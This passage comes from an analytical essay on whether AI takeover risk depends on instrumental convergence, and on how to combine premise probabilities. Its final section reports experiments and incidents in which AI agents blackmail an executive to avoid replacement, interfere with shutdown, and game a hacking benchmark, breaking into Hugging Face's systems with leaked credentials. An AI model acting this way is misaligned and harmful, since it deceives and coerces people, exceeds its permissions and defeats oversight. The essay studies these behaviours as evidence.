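The argument doesn't need the catastrophic pursuit claim. A company that replaces its accountants with software isn't trying to do anything that would disempower humanity, and neither are its competitors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event as its cause.

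Competition also makes motives less important. Suppose half the companies in an industry want to keep human managers, and this raises their prices by 10%. If customers care only about price, those companies will shrink. Eventually, most of the remaining companies will have automated management, as if every owner had wanted growth above all else.

Thorstad's point about agents with several goals is weaker here. Company owners have several goals too, but under fierce competition, those who sacrifice profit for their other goals may go out of business.

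Competition isn't always fierce. A company with no close rival can act on some scruples, and a regulator can impose the same costs on every company in an industry. Davidson thinks the leaders of a few states and AI companies could coordinate without too much difficulty, especially with help from truthful AI. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied in the same discussion that people who cooperate still argue over how to divide the gains. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a deal where they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. The two sides disagree largely about how strongly the most powerful people will compete with each other, which neither has measured.

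The argument from gradual disempowerment relies on a moderate form of instrumental convergence, one that applies to human institutions and is supported by a great deal of historical evidence. For most of the process, the argument requires no assumption about machines' goals.

The end of the process is harder to explain without instrumental convergence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states might become totalitarian entities that optimise for their own persistence and power and treat people as threats or inconveniences. If AI systems ran such a state and no official could redirect it, the state would be much like an AI agent. Carlsmith might count it as a single APS system. The claim that this state would resist citizens who tried to regain control is then very similar to the claim that an AI would resist being switched off.

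Selection could be another explanation, because states that failed to defend themselves might not last. But there are only about 200 states, and few disappear in a century, so selection might be slow. A critic of instrumental convergence could therefore accept that people would lose most of their influence but still think they might be able to take it back.

### Getting what people can measure

Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Machine learning improves performance on whatever people can measure, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve easy-to-measure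 goals and hard-to-measure ones.

A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime and increase people's sense of security. At first, the AI would probably do this by preventing crimes. As it improved, it might get better results by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Advisers might similarly manipulate investors into believing that their money was having an effect.

For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano thinks fixing the measures would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would have to automate the corrections, and the systems making those corrections would also pursue easily measured goals. People might never agree on when things had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

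This argument relies on the difference between a measure and what people care about instead of on instrumental convergence. Davidson's objection to gradual disempowerment also applies here. If AI systems are so capable, people could have millions of them work on alignment. If the systems were roughly on people's side, they would make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If they secretly sabotaged the work, they would be seeking power, and the usual takeover argument would apply again.

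Davidson also replies that an AI might do only enough to earn its reward, without sabotaging anything or caring whether the research succeeded. Companies might choose not to offer truthful AI because it made them look bad, or because customers preferred flattery. AI would then stay somewhat misaligned for a long time, though Davidson thinks people would probably notice.

Christiano's argument may rely on instrumental convergence when he predicts that millions of optimizers will eventually oppose large-scale attempts to fix the problem. A program that reduces reported crime has no obvious reason to oppose reform. If it plans far ahead, it might resist because reform would lower its future score, but then it is protecting itself as a means to its goal. The argument can avoid assuming instrumental convergence if opposition is only a side effect. For example, training could favour a tactic that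 hides failures from the public because it raises the score, and the tactic would also make reform less likely. Opposition of this kind would probably be less organised and easier to overcome.

The second half of Christiano's post relies on the thesis more openly. Training searches through many policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, since performing well is a way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would find such policies. One reason to worry is that "a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking behavior", whereas the intended goal is a narrower target.

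That is instrumental convergence combined with a count of possible goals, so Thorstad's objections to such counts apply. Christiano also gives a reason for optimism. Training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be useful. Anyone who cites the post as an alternative to instrumental convergence can rely only on the first half.

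### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that evolutionary pressures tend to favour selfish species, probably including future AIs, and that this could lead to human extinction. Natural selection can act on non-living things if they vary, later versions inherit traits from earlier ones, and those traits affect how widely each version spreads. AI systems could meet these conditions, since companies copy and modify the models that do well.

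Suppose 1% of AI systems have a trait that leads companies to make 10% more copies of them in each generation. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it after *t* generations is

(1/99) × 1.1^t

After 49 generations, most systems have the trait. No system has to want to spread, or know that it is spreading.

"Selfish" also describes an effect here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses the word for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because people then have less control over what goes on inside them.

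But people do much of the selecting. They have bred dogs for thousands of years, mostly choosing friendly and useful ones, without losing control of them. If people made 10% fewer copies of the selfish systems, fewer than one system in 10,000 would have the trait after the same 49 generations. The argument therefore depends on selfish traits helping systems spread even when people do much of the selecting.

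A defender can reply that a breeder sees how a dog behaves, whereas a company may not see what a model will do in new circumstances. Customers may also prefer traits that are bad for humanity. For example, an AI that acts without waiting for approval is faster, and each customer benefits from the speed while everyone shares the loss of control. This reply is plausible for traits that people find convenient, but less so for open hostility, which customers would have good reason to avoid.

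The argument needs influence to be useful for spreading, but not for a wide range of final goals, so it can survive without instrumental convergence. It does need enough competition and enough generations. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith takes up the long-term version of this worry, asking whether good values have inherent disadvantages against "locust-like" ones. A single dominant developer could largely prevent such a contest by carefully controlling which systems it copied, although it would then have a great deal of power itself.

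### People who use AI to take power

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes a danger that comes from AI systems obeying the wrong people. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader could manage with far fewer human supporters. Forethought, a research organisation, concentrates on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It identifies three main risk factors:

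- Leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to them alone.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the abilities needed for a coup.

Forethought thinks that a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

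In this argument, human motives replace instrumental convergence as the reason someone would seek power. Some plotters may want power as a means to something else, and others for its own sake. The argument works either way, because history clearly shows that some people try to seize countries when they have the chance.

Forethought's risk factors make a coup easier to imagine, but it is harder to show that the result would be a permanent catastrophe for humanity. Dictators die, their supporters quarrel, and rival countries may defeat them. A defender can reply that AI soldiers and officials wouldn't grow old or change sides, and might go on enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. But this describes one country, and roughly all humans would be disempowered only if the regime also defeated or outgrew every other state, or if similar coups happened in many places.

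A coup could also reintroduce the risk from misaligned AI. Plotters would have to trust AI systems with weapons and institutions, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep the systems in check. If the systems had aims of their own, they would be well placed to keep the power they had seized. This version of the argument needs the premise that AI systems would seek power, but the version in which people stage a coup with truly obedient systems doesn't.

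People could also use AI to kill on a vast scale, for instance by designing a new biological weapon. Few people want to kill everyone, and even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. But one capable group might be enough, and a war could escalate out of control without anyone intending extinction. The probability of such a catastrophe depends on who can get these weapons and how good the defences are, not on the AI's motives.

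### Power-seeking that comes from training

An AI might also seek power without having worked out that power would help it. Taylor suggests that models can develop power-seeking tendencies that are not instrumental through both reinforcement learning and persona selection, in which a model takes on a kind of character found in its training text.

Imitation is the simpler case. Human writing contains many ambitious people and many fictional machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that took on such a character might resist shutdown because the character would. A reinforcement learning agent might train on thousands of tasks in which extra time, money or computer access improved its score. It could come to value these things for themselves, as some people keep accumulating money they will never spend.

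One might object that a tendency like this is more like a bad habit than a plan, so developers could notice it in minor cases and train it away. A model that grabbed power for no further reason might also try when it was unlikely to succeed, and fail. A failed attempt could do a lot of damage without coming close to disempowering humanity.

A system can skilfully pursue something it wants for its own sake. It might also be harder to satisfy, because an AI that values power itself could always want more, whereas one that wants power only to finish a task has less use for it once the task is done. We need experiments to find out whether training produces a mild habit of seeking power or a strong desire for it, because we can't settle this by reasoning about possible goals.

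The reinforcement version still uses the usefulness claim, because training can strengthen a tendency to seek power only if power helps with many training tasks. The imitation version doesn't need that claim. Both fit within Carlsmith's premises, which don't require the system to seek power as a means. A person who expects learned power-seeking therefore has another reason to believe those premises, but no separate danger to add to Carlsmith's total. Hadshar's version of the argument covers only power sought as a means, so it excludes both.

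### What a refutation would leave standing

Arepo argues that predictions of AI takeover implicitly rely heavily on instrumental convergence. The table shows how the alternative arguments would fare if critics established either of two conclusions about AI systems. The second conclusion is stronger than any Thorstad defends.

| Argument | If AIs would seek only modest power as a means | If AIs would never seek power as a means |
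|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Mostly unaffected | People could more easily regain control at the end |
| Measurable proxies | Mostly unaffected | Opposition to reform would have to be a side effect |
| Christiano's influence-seeking policies | The final loss of control is harder to explain | The main reason to expect such policies disappears |
| Selection | Unaffected | Unaffected if selfish traits spread without planning |
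| Coups and mass harm by people | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Learned power-seeking | Unaffected if the AI values power for itself | Unaffected if the AI values power for itself |

Even if the stronger conclusion were true, there would still be reason to worry about human rulers and about institutions that no longer needed people. It would most weaken claims that a loss of control would be permanent. If AI systems never defended their position as a means to their goals, people who had gradually become dependent on them might only need to agree among themselves to change course. That could still be very difficult if their governments were competing with each other, or if the people who benefited from the new arrangements controlled the police.

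Refuting instrumental convergence would also change which precautions made sense. Research on stopping AI systems from seeking power would become less urgent, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. The risk of coups could even be higher if AI systems would never take power for themselves, because someone trying to seize power could rely on them more.

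## Whether every premise must hold or any of several routes is enough

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive because it reaches its conclusion only if all six premises hold. Adding a premise can therefore only lower the probability of the conclusion. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several routes is enough, and adding more can only raise that probability. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites Carlsmith's report as an example of a conjunctive model and a later post by Soares as an example of a disjunctive one. It adds that both kinds of model are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

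Soares and others at MIRI think multiplying the probabilities of premises produces estimates that are much too low. If they are right, someone could accept a weaker form of instrumental convergence than Carlsmith does and still reach an estimate of 5% or more.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, which comes to about a 2% chance of passing all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%, while Silver's figures for the remaining two stages implied 25%.

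Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes three main ways in which such estimates go wrong:

- Forecasters don't condition properly. To judge the fifth stage, they have to imagine that Trump has already won the first four and change their view of him accordingly. People change their minds much less after an imagined victory than after a real one.
- They overlook alternative routes. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one.
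- They avoid extreme probabilities. If people give every stage something near 50%, a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages gives the correct probability that all of them will happen, however many there are, so Yudkowsky's advice never to use this method goes too far. Mistakes come from using the wrong numbers or forgetting that the outcome could happen in some other way.

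The Trump example also supports a smaller correction than it might seem to. If we keep Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and use the markets' 75% for the rest, we get

0.5⁴ × 0.75 ≈ 0.047

or about 5%. Silver's estimate was too low by a factor of three on this reckoning, but Trump's nomination would still have looked very unlikely in August 2015.

### Soares's numbers and Carlsmith's replies

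In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

If the number of premises largely determined the total, the three-premise version should have produced a much higher total than the six-premise version. It produced 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six-premise version. This is only weak evidence in Carlsmith's favour, because he may have chosen the shorter version's probabilities with the longer version's total in mind.

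Soares's own probabilities for the three premises are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then made quick guesses for all six premises and got 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy either, and said his real estimate was higher than both figures.

Carlsmith and Soares multiplied probabilities for the same three premises, so most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from the probabilities they chose, not the structure of the argument. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for the arrival of APS systems and changed nothing else, his total would rise only to 6%. If he kept his own 65% for that premise and adopted Soares's other two figures, it would rise to 59%. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to build safe systems and what unsafe ones would do. Carlsmith suspects that he is moderately more optimistic than Soares about many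 separate things, and that these differences add up.

Carlsmith also replies that some predictions really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities is right. A good argument should have only as many steps as the subject requires. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe requires at least two, because advanced AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result, and he thinks three is close to the minimum.

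An argument with fewer premises can also hide conditions without removing them. The last premise of Carlsmith's short version combines premises 4, 5 and 6 of the longer one, so a reader may overlook one of them and assign too high a probability.

According to Soares, Carlsmith acknowledges in his report that his estimates are lower bounds but treats them as fairly close to the truth. Carlsmith told Soares that his premises mainly miss cases where the incentives to build APS systems are weak, or where alignment is easy but people fail at it anyway. He doubted that these cases made up anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

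Garfinkel's experience suggests that the method can mislead even a careful forecaster. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where Carlsmith collected responses to the report, Garfinkel says his probabilities for the premises implied a total risk of only 0.4%. This surprised him, because he would have predicted a couple of percent. He thought the number of premises might have made the figure too low, even if the argument really does depend on many premises all being true.

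Small changes to the probability of each premise can produce a gap that large. Assigning 40% to each of the six premises gives 0.4%, while assigning 52% to each gives 2%. Few people can tell whether they are 40% or 52% confident in something. But the mismatch doesn't show which figure is wrong, since a direct guess about human extinction or disempowerment is hardly more reliable than six guesses about its parts. A later survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, examined whether the products of their premise probabilities differed from their direct estimates.

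### What proper conditioning can do to the total

How strongly AI systems tend to seek power affects several of Carlsmith's premises at once. Suppose a forecaster thinks this tendency is equally likely to be strong or weak, and gives premises 3, 4 and 5 the following probabilities in each case. Within each row, the premises are independent.

| Tendency to seek power | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All three |
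|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 90% | 70% | 44.1% |
| Weak | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Average | 40% | 65% | 40% | 22.3% |

The averages for the separate premises are exactly Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying them gives 10.4%, less than half of the correct 22.3%. Premises 1, 2 and 6 keep Carlsmith's probabilities of 65%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 0.494. The overall risk is therefore

0.494 × 0.223 ≈ 0.11

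or about 11%, while multiplying the averages gives about 5%.

The averages give the wrong answer because each true premise is evidence that the tendency is strong. If premise 3 is true, the chance of a strong tendency rises from 50% to 87.5%. If premise 4 is also true, it rises to 94%. The correct conditional probabilities for the three premises are therefore 40%, 84% and 66%, and their product, 22%, needs no further adjustment.

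This doesn't prove that Carlsmith's estimate should have been 11%. He presents his 65% and 40% as conditional probabilities. If he imagined the earlier premises coming true and revised his views accordingly, those figures already include the effect, and 5% is the right product. He made the mistake only if he judged each premise more or less separately, and we can't tell from the figures alone whether he did.

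Conditioning can also lower the total. Suppose that in half of the possible futures, misalignment is so widespread that it frightens governments into building excellent defences, so premise 3 has a probability of 70% and premise 5 only 10%. In the other half, these figures are reversed. Premise 4 stays at 65% throughout. The averages are the same as before, but the overall risk is now about 2%.

Soares expects the links between premises to raise the overall probability, because if the first few premises hold, some underlying cause probably makes the later ones likely too. Carlsmith accepts this in general and suggests some possible causes, such as very fast AI progress concentrated in a few places, or a society that handles most things badly. He would rather state such a cause as a separate premise than let it influence the others unnoticed. He also thinks some of the uncertainties are largely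 unrelated. For example, how easy alignment is seems to have no direct bearing on when advanced AI arrives.

In the example with two tendencies, proper conditioning doubles the estimate to 11% but doesn't make it less dependent on instrumental convergence. The possibility that the tendency is strong accounts for 99% of that estimate. The estimate would rise to 22% for someone who became certain that the tendency was strong and fall to 0.2% for someone who became certain that it was weak.

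### Asking how humanity survives

Carlsmith also restated his argument as a list of ways humanity might avoid catastrophe, and put the chance of avoiding it at 95%. Soares wasn't reassured, because any one of those ways would be enough, so a forecaster who gives each a moderate probability will always conclude that survival is likely. He suggested instead listing things that all have to go right. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and deal with it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he stressed weren't his own, would give a 22.5% chance of survival.

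Carlsmith replied that the result depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three. For instance, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity were certain to survive with all three and had a 50% chance otherwise, its overall chance of survival would be about 61%, not 22.5%.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, had a similar concern. He thought the premises led readers to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when they should ask how the world could reach a condition in which no developer would deploy such a system. He compared this to looking for "win conditions" in a board game. For example, the main developers might slow down while more limited AI systems help police dangerous ones. Such a condition could be hard to reach with many developers, so very high probabilities for some premises might be justified even if they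 felt overconfident. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiplied to 30%.

Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches such a condition, but thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other subjects, including human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. The timing also differs, because Carlsmith asks about catastrophe by 2070, and the world could reach that date without a catastrophe and still not be safe.

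Soares developed the idea in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which he posted under the name So8res. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and says that a lot of things have to go right to prevent it. They fall into three groups:

- The world has to give a leading organisation enough time and a workable plan for using AI to prevent disaster.
- Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, which includes noticing every deadly difficulty early enough.
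- The organisation has to distinguish real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and stop its technology from leaking to less careful groups.

Soares anticipates the objection that this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He concedes that the requirements are correlated, because a society competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. He also accepts that an excellent technical solution might make up for poor organisation. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity's general competence is low, and cites the response to Covid-19 as evidence.

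*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to an outcome can make the total far too high. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 10%. If a forecaster gives each route 3% instead, the total becomes about 26%. The post adds that people rarely do this calculation explicitly and tend to say only that the case is disjunctive, which makes the overestimate harder to notice.

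The same argument can be presented either way. One commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* cited De Morgan's laws, by which denying that several things are all true is equivalent to saying that at least one is false. If catastrophe requires all six of Carlsmith's premises, one false premise is enough for survival. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the ways this could happen "survival stories". In one, AI systems become extremely powerful but don't destroy humanity because people succeed in aligning them.

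The items on Soares's list are necessary only if there is a dangerous AI system to guard against. If AI systems had no tendency to seek power, humanity could survive them without wise organisations or decades of preparation. Soares acknowledges this when he calls the list a toy model that assumes a real alignment problem and limited time to solve it.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

The same dispute returned in 2025–26, after Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that might prevent catastrophe and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

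| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that each estimate explicitly assumed the other safeguards had failed. The essay contrasts this with Silver's forecast. According to the essay, if Trump had won the early stages, he would very probably win the later ones, but misaligned agents that caused no early alarm still might not be able to kill everyone.

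Harms replied that claiming to have conditioned on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it well. Bentham's Bulldog had defended the low total partly by taking "the outside view on each step", relying on general grounds for uncertainty instead of the details of the imagined situation. Harms showed that the same approach can produce the opposite conclusion. If you split the next hundred years into single years and give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, the chance of extinction is 63%.

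His most convincing example of poor conditioning concerns the third row of the table. Several of the sophisticated methods that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for, such as using reinforcement learning to shape an AI's drives, resemble the ordinary training that has already failed by that stage. If that failure cut the chance of success in the third row from 70% to 30%, the final risk would rise from 2.6% to about 6%.

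Harms also objects to the 60% for near misses. An AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only 33%. Harms's own criticism applies to this calculation, because it treats the steps as independent when they are clearly related. A world frightened enough to unite against an AI and defeat it would be much more likely than usual to ban the technology afterwards. Still, if we use 33% for near misses and 30% for sophisticated methods, the total reaches about 10%.

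The missing routes Harms mentions are people misusing an obedient AI, a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones, gradual disempowerment, and dangers nobody has thought of. Bentham's Bulldog left some of these out on purpose, because the 2.6% estimate covers only misaligned AI. He separately puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment in which AI plays some other part at about 8%.

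Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and it might turn out fine if they do. This removes the temptation to count the same reason for hope twice, but it wouldn't change the overall estimate of someone whose beliefs stayed the same. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply a 90% chance that people build superintelligence and a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if they do, which again multiply to 2.6%.

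### Whether extra routes reduce the need for the thesis

Having many routes to catastrophe makes an argument rely less on instrumental convergence only if some of the routes don't depend on it. A careless company might deploy a dangerous system, a spy might steal one, or one might escape from a laboratory before anyone decided to release it. These routes differ in how the system gets loose, but each leads to a takeover only if the system then seeks a great deal of power.

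Suppose there are ten such routes, and each has an independent 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if AI systems have a dangerous tendency to seek power, and no chance if they don't. Someone who gives that tendency a probability of 50% should put the total at

0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.45

or 45%. Adding more routes could never take it above 50%. If a critic persuaded this person to lower the 50% to 5%, the total would fall to 4.5%, however many routes remained on the list.

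If one route to catastrophe doesn't depend on AI systems tending to seek power, the total risk is at least the probability of that route. For example, if there were a 5% chance that people would use obedient AI systems to cause a permanent catastrophe, the total risk would be at least 5% even if AI systems never sought power.

Most of the extra routes in this dispute also depend on instrumental convergence. Soares's list is almost entirely about how people might fail to prevent a misaligned system from causing disaster. The cases that Carlsmith's argument leaves out, such as a system that nobody had strong incentives to build, still end with an AI seeking power. Of the routes that Harms adds, the single rogue AI depends on instrumental convergence, while human misuse doesn't and gradual disempowerment mostly doesn't.

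A commenter named titotal made the related criticism that So8res's post omits the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and that it equates failing to align AI with extinction, although a system might do things people don't want without killing them. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. He noted that in Go, only about a year separated the first AI victory over a professional from the last human victory over a leading program. His reply supports the claim that an AI could win a conflict but gives no reason to think it would start one.

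### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether splitting a forecast into stages makes it too low. They could ask some forecasters for a single probability, give others three premises and others six, and compare the answers on many questions whose outcomes soon become known. Arbital's Trump example is only one case, and people chose to discuss it because the forecast failed. If six-stage forecasts regularly gave a 5% probability to events that happened 15% of the time, there would be good reason to raise Carlsmith's figure. Some uncertainty would remain, because people may reason differently about AI takeover than about elections.

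Forecasters could also check how well they condition on a premise. Before Carlsmith's first premise comes true, they could write down the probabilities they would give the others if it did, then estimate them again once companies have built APS systems. If most forecasters sharply raised their estimates without learning anything else important, they had probably failed to imagine the first premise properly. New safety research or evidence about how the systems behave could also change their estimates, so they would need to record their reasons.

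Neither test would show how strong the tendency to seek power is. In the conditioning example, a forecaster whose arithmetic is correct could still put the risk anywhere from 0.2% to 22%, depending on how likely they think the strong tendency is. To narrow that range, they need evidence about how AI systems behave when they have a chance to gain power.

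## What the measured behaviour of current models says about the premise

Researchers have given AI models chances to resist shutdown, coerce people and take resources, partly to find out whether their tendency to seek power is strong or weak. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is further evidence, though nobody planned it as an experiment. None of this directly gives the probability that the power-seeking premise is true, because a test measures how often one model seeks power in one situation, such as in 7 runs out of 100, and the premise is about future systems in situations nobody can list in advance.

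Test results can still limit our estimates of how common a behaviour is and make the premise more or less believable. To use them, we need to distinguish what a model can do from its propensity, which is how often it behaves a certain way in ordinary use.

### The evidence in 2023

In 2023, Hadshar called the evidence for misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". The best-supported part of the argument was specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers specified but not what they wanted. One healthcare system, deployed in 2019, used patients' expected costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients' care, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

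Hadshar found no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. The closest evidence was about what models wrote. In a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, larger language models, and those with more training on human feedback, were more likely to express a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown. That is weak evidence about behaviour, since a model gives up nothing by writing such an answer and its training data includes many stories about machines that talk this way.

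The lack of examples was also weak evidence, because the systems of 2023 may not have been capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. That explanation is less convincing now that agents work for days at a time, so good or bad behaviour is stronger evidence than it was then.

### Experiments with invented scenarios

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

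Anthropic designed the scenario to make blackmail tempting and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The rates therefore show how these models would act in such a situation, but provide little evidence about how often they would face one.

To examine whether the models were only playing a part in an obvious drama, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. If it had only been acting out a story, noticing that the story was invented should not have made so much difference. The comparison is limited because the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail more likely.

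In the same year, the nonprofit Palisade Research asked models to solve simple maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused, because it had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They reran the experiment with instructions that made clear which of the two took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried more models and wordings. Clearer instructions often reduced the resistance, but some models still interfered with the shutdown, in one case 97% of the time.

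Confusion therefore explains much of the original result but probably not all of the later ones. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems does so for the same reason Omohundro's chess robot would. The experiments don't show whether it would still resist after solving the last problem, which matters a great deal for whether it would try to keep power permanently.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gave little weight to staged demonstrations and propensity benchmarks. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. But it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

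METR spent a month assessing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made the deployment very hard to remove. The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, so this kind of assessment may miss the worst cases.

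### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began during ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. An agent passes an exercise by using a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. In OpenAI's tests, there were 198 exercises that no model had solved, and some of these were impossible because of mistakes nobody had noticed. Agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI, the 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of the total but 93% of those agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board.

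The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data for any exercise, but they believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained it and disqualify them for cheating. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked. But OpenAI wasn't running one, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used login credentials they had found on the public internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 parts of its production system. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, in a statement quoted in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026). The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI detected the suspicious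 activity on its own side six days later.

METR used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their private reasoning for joining the attack. METR chose these agents from those that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
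| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, so small differences between the numbers mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Nearly all of the agents sought something to help them pass, and two thirds also sought access or equipment that could be useful for many purposes.

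### Whether the agents were seeking power

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and later understood it as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The LessWrong post *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* uses the term "score-seeking" rather than "reward hacking", and distinguishes it from scheming, in which a model hides its misalignment throughout development to serve a long-term aim.

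These terms describe the agents' ultimate goals, while instrumental convergence is about how they pursued them. An agent can want nothing except a high score and still seek power as a means to it. These agents gathered credentials, administrator rights and control of other people's computers because they expected these things to help. This is an example of the pursuit claim on a limited scale. If the agents were capable enough to count, their behaviour also seems to satisfy Hadshar's power-seeking step, so there is now at least one public example of the kind Hadshar could not find in 2023.

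This behaviour is not an example of the catastrophic pursuit claim. METR and OpenAI found nothing to suggest that the agents aimed for lasting control over people. The agents didn't consistently preserve themselves either. Because the results might help other agents, some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs. In one message, a volunteer was asked to accept "permadeath".

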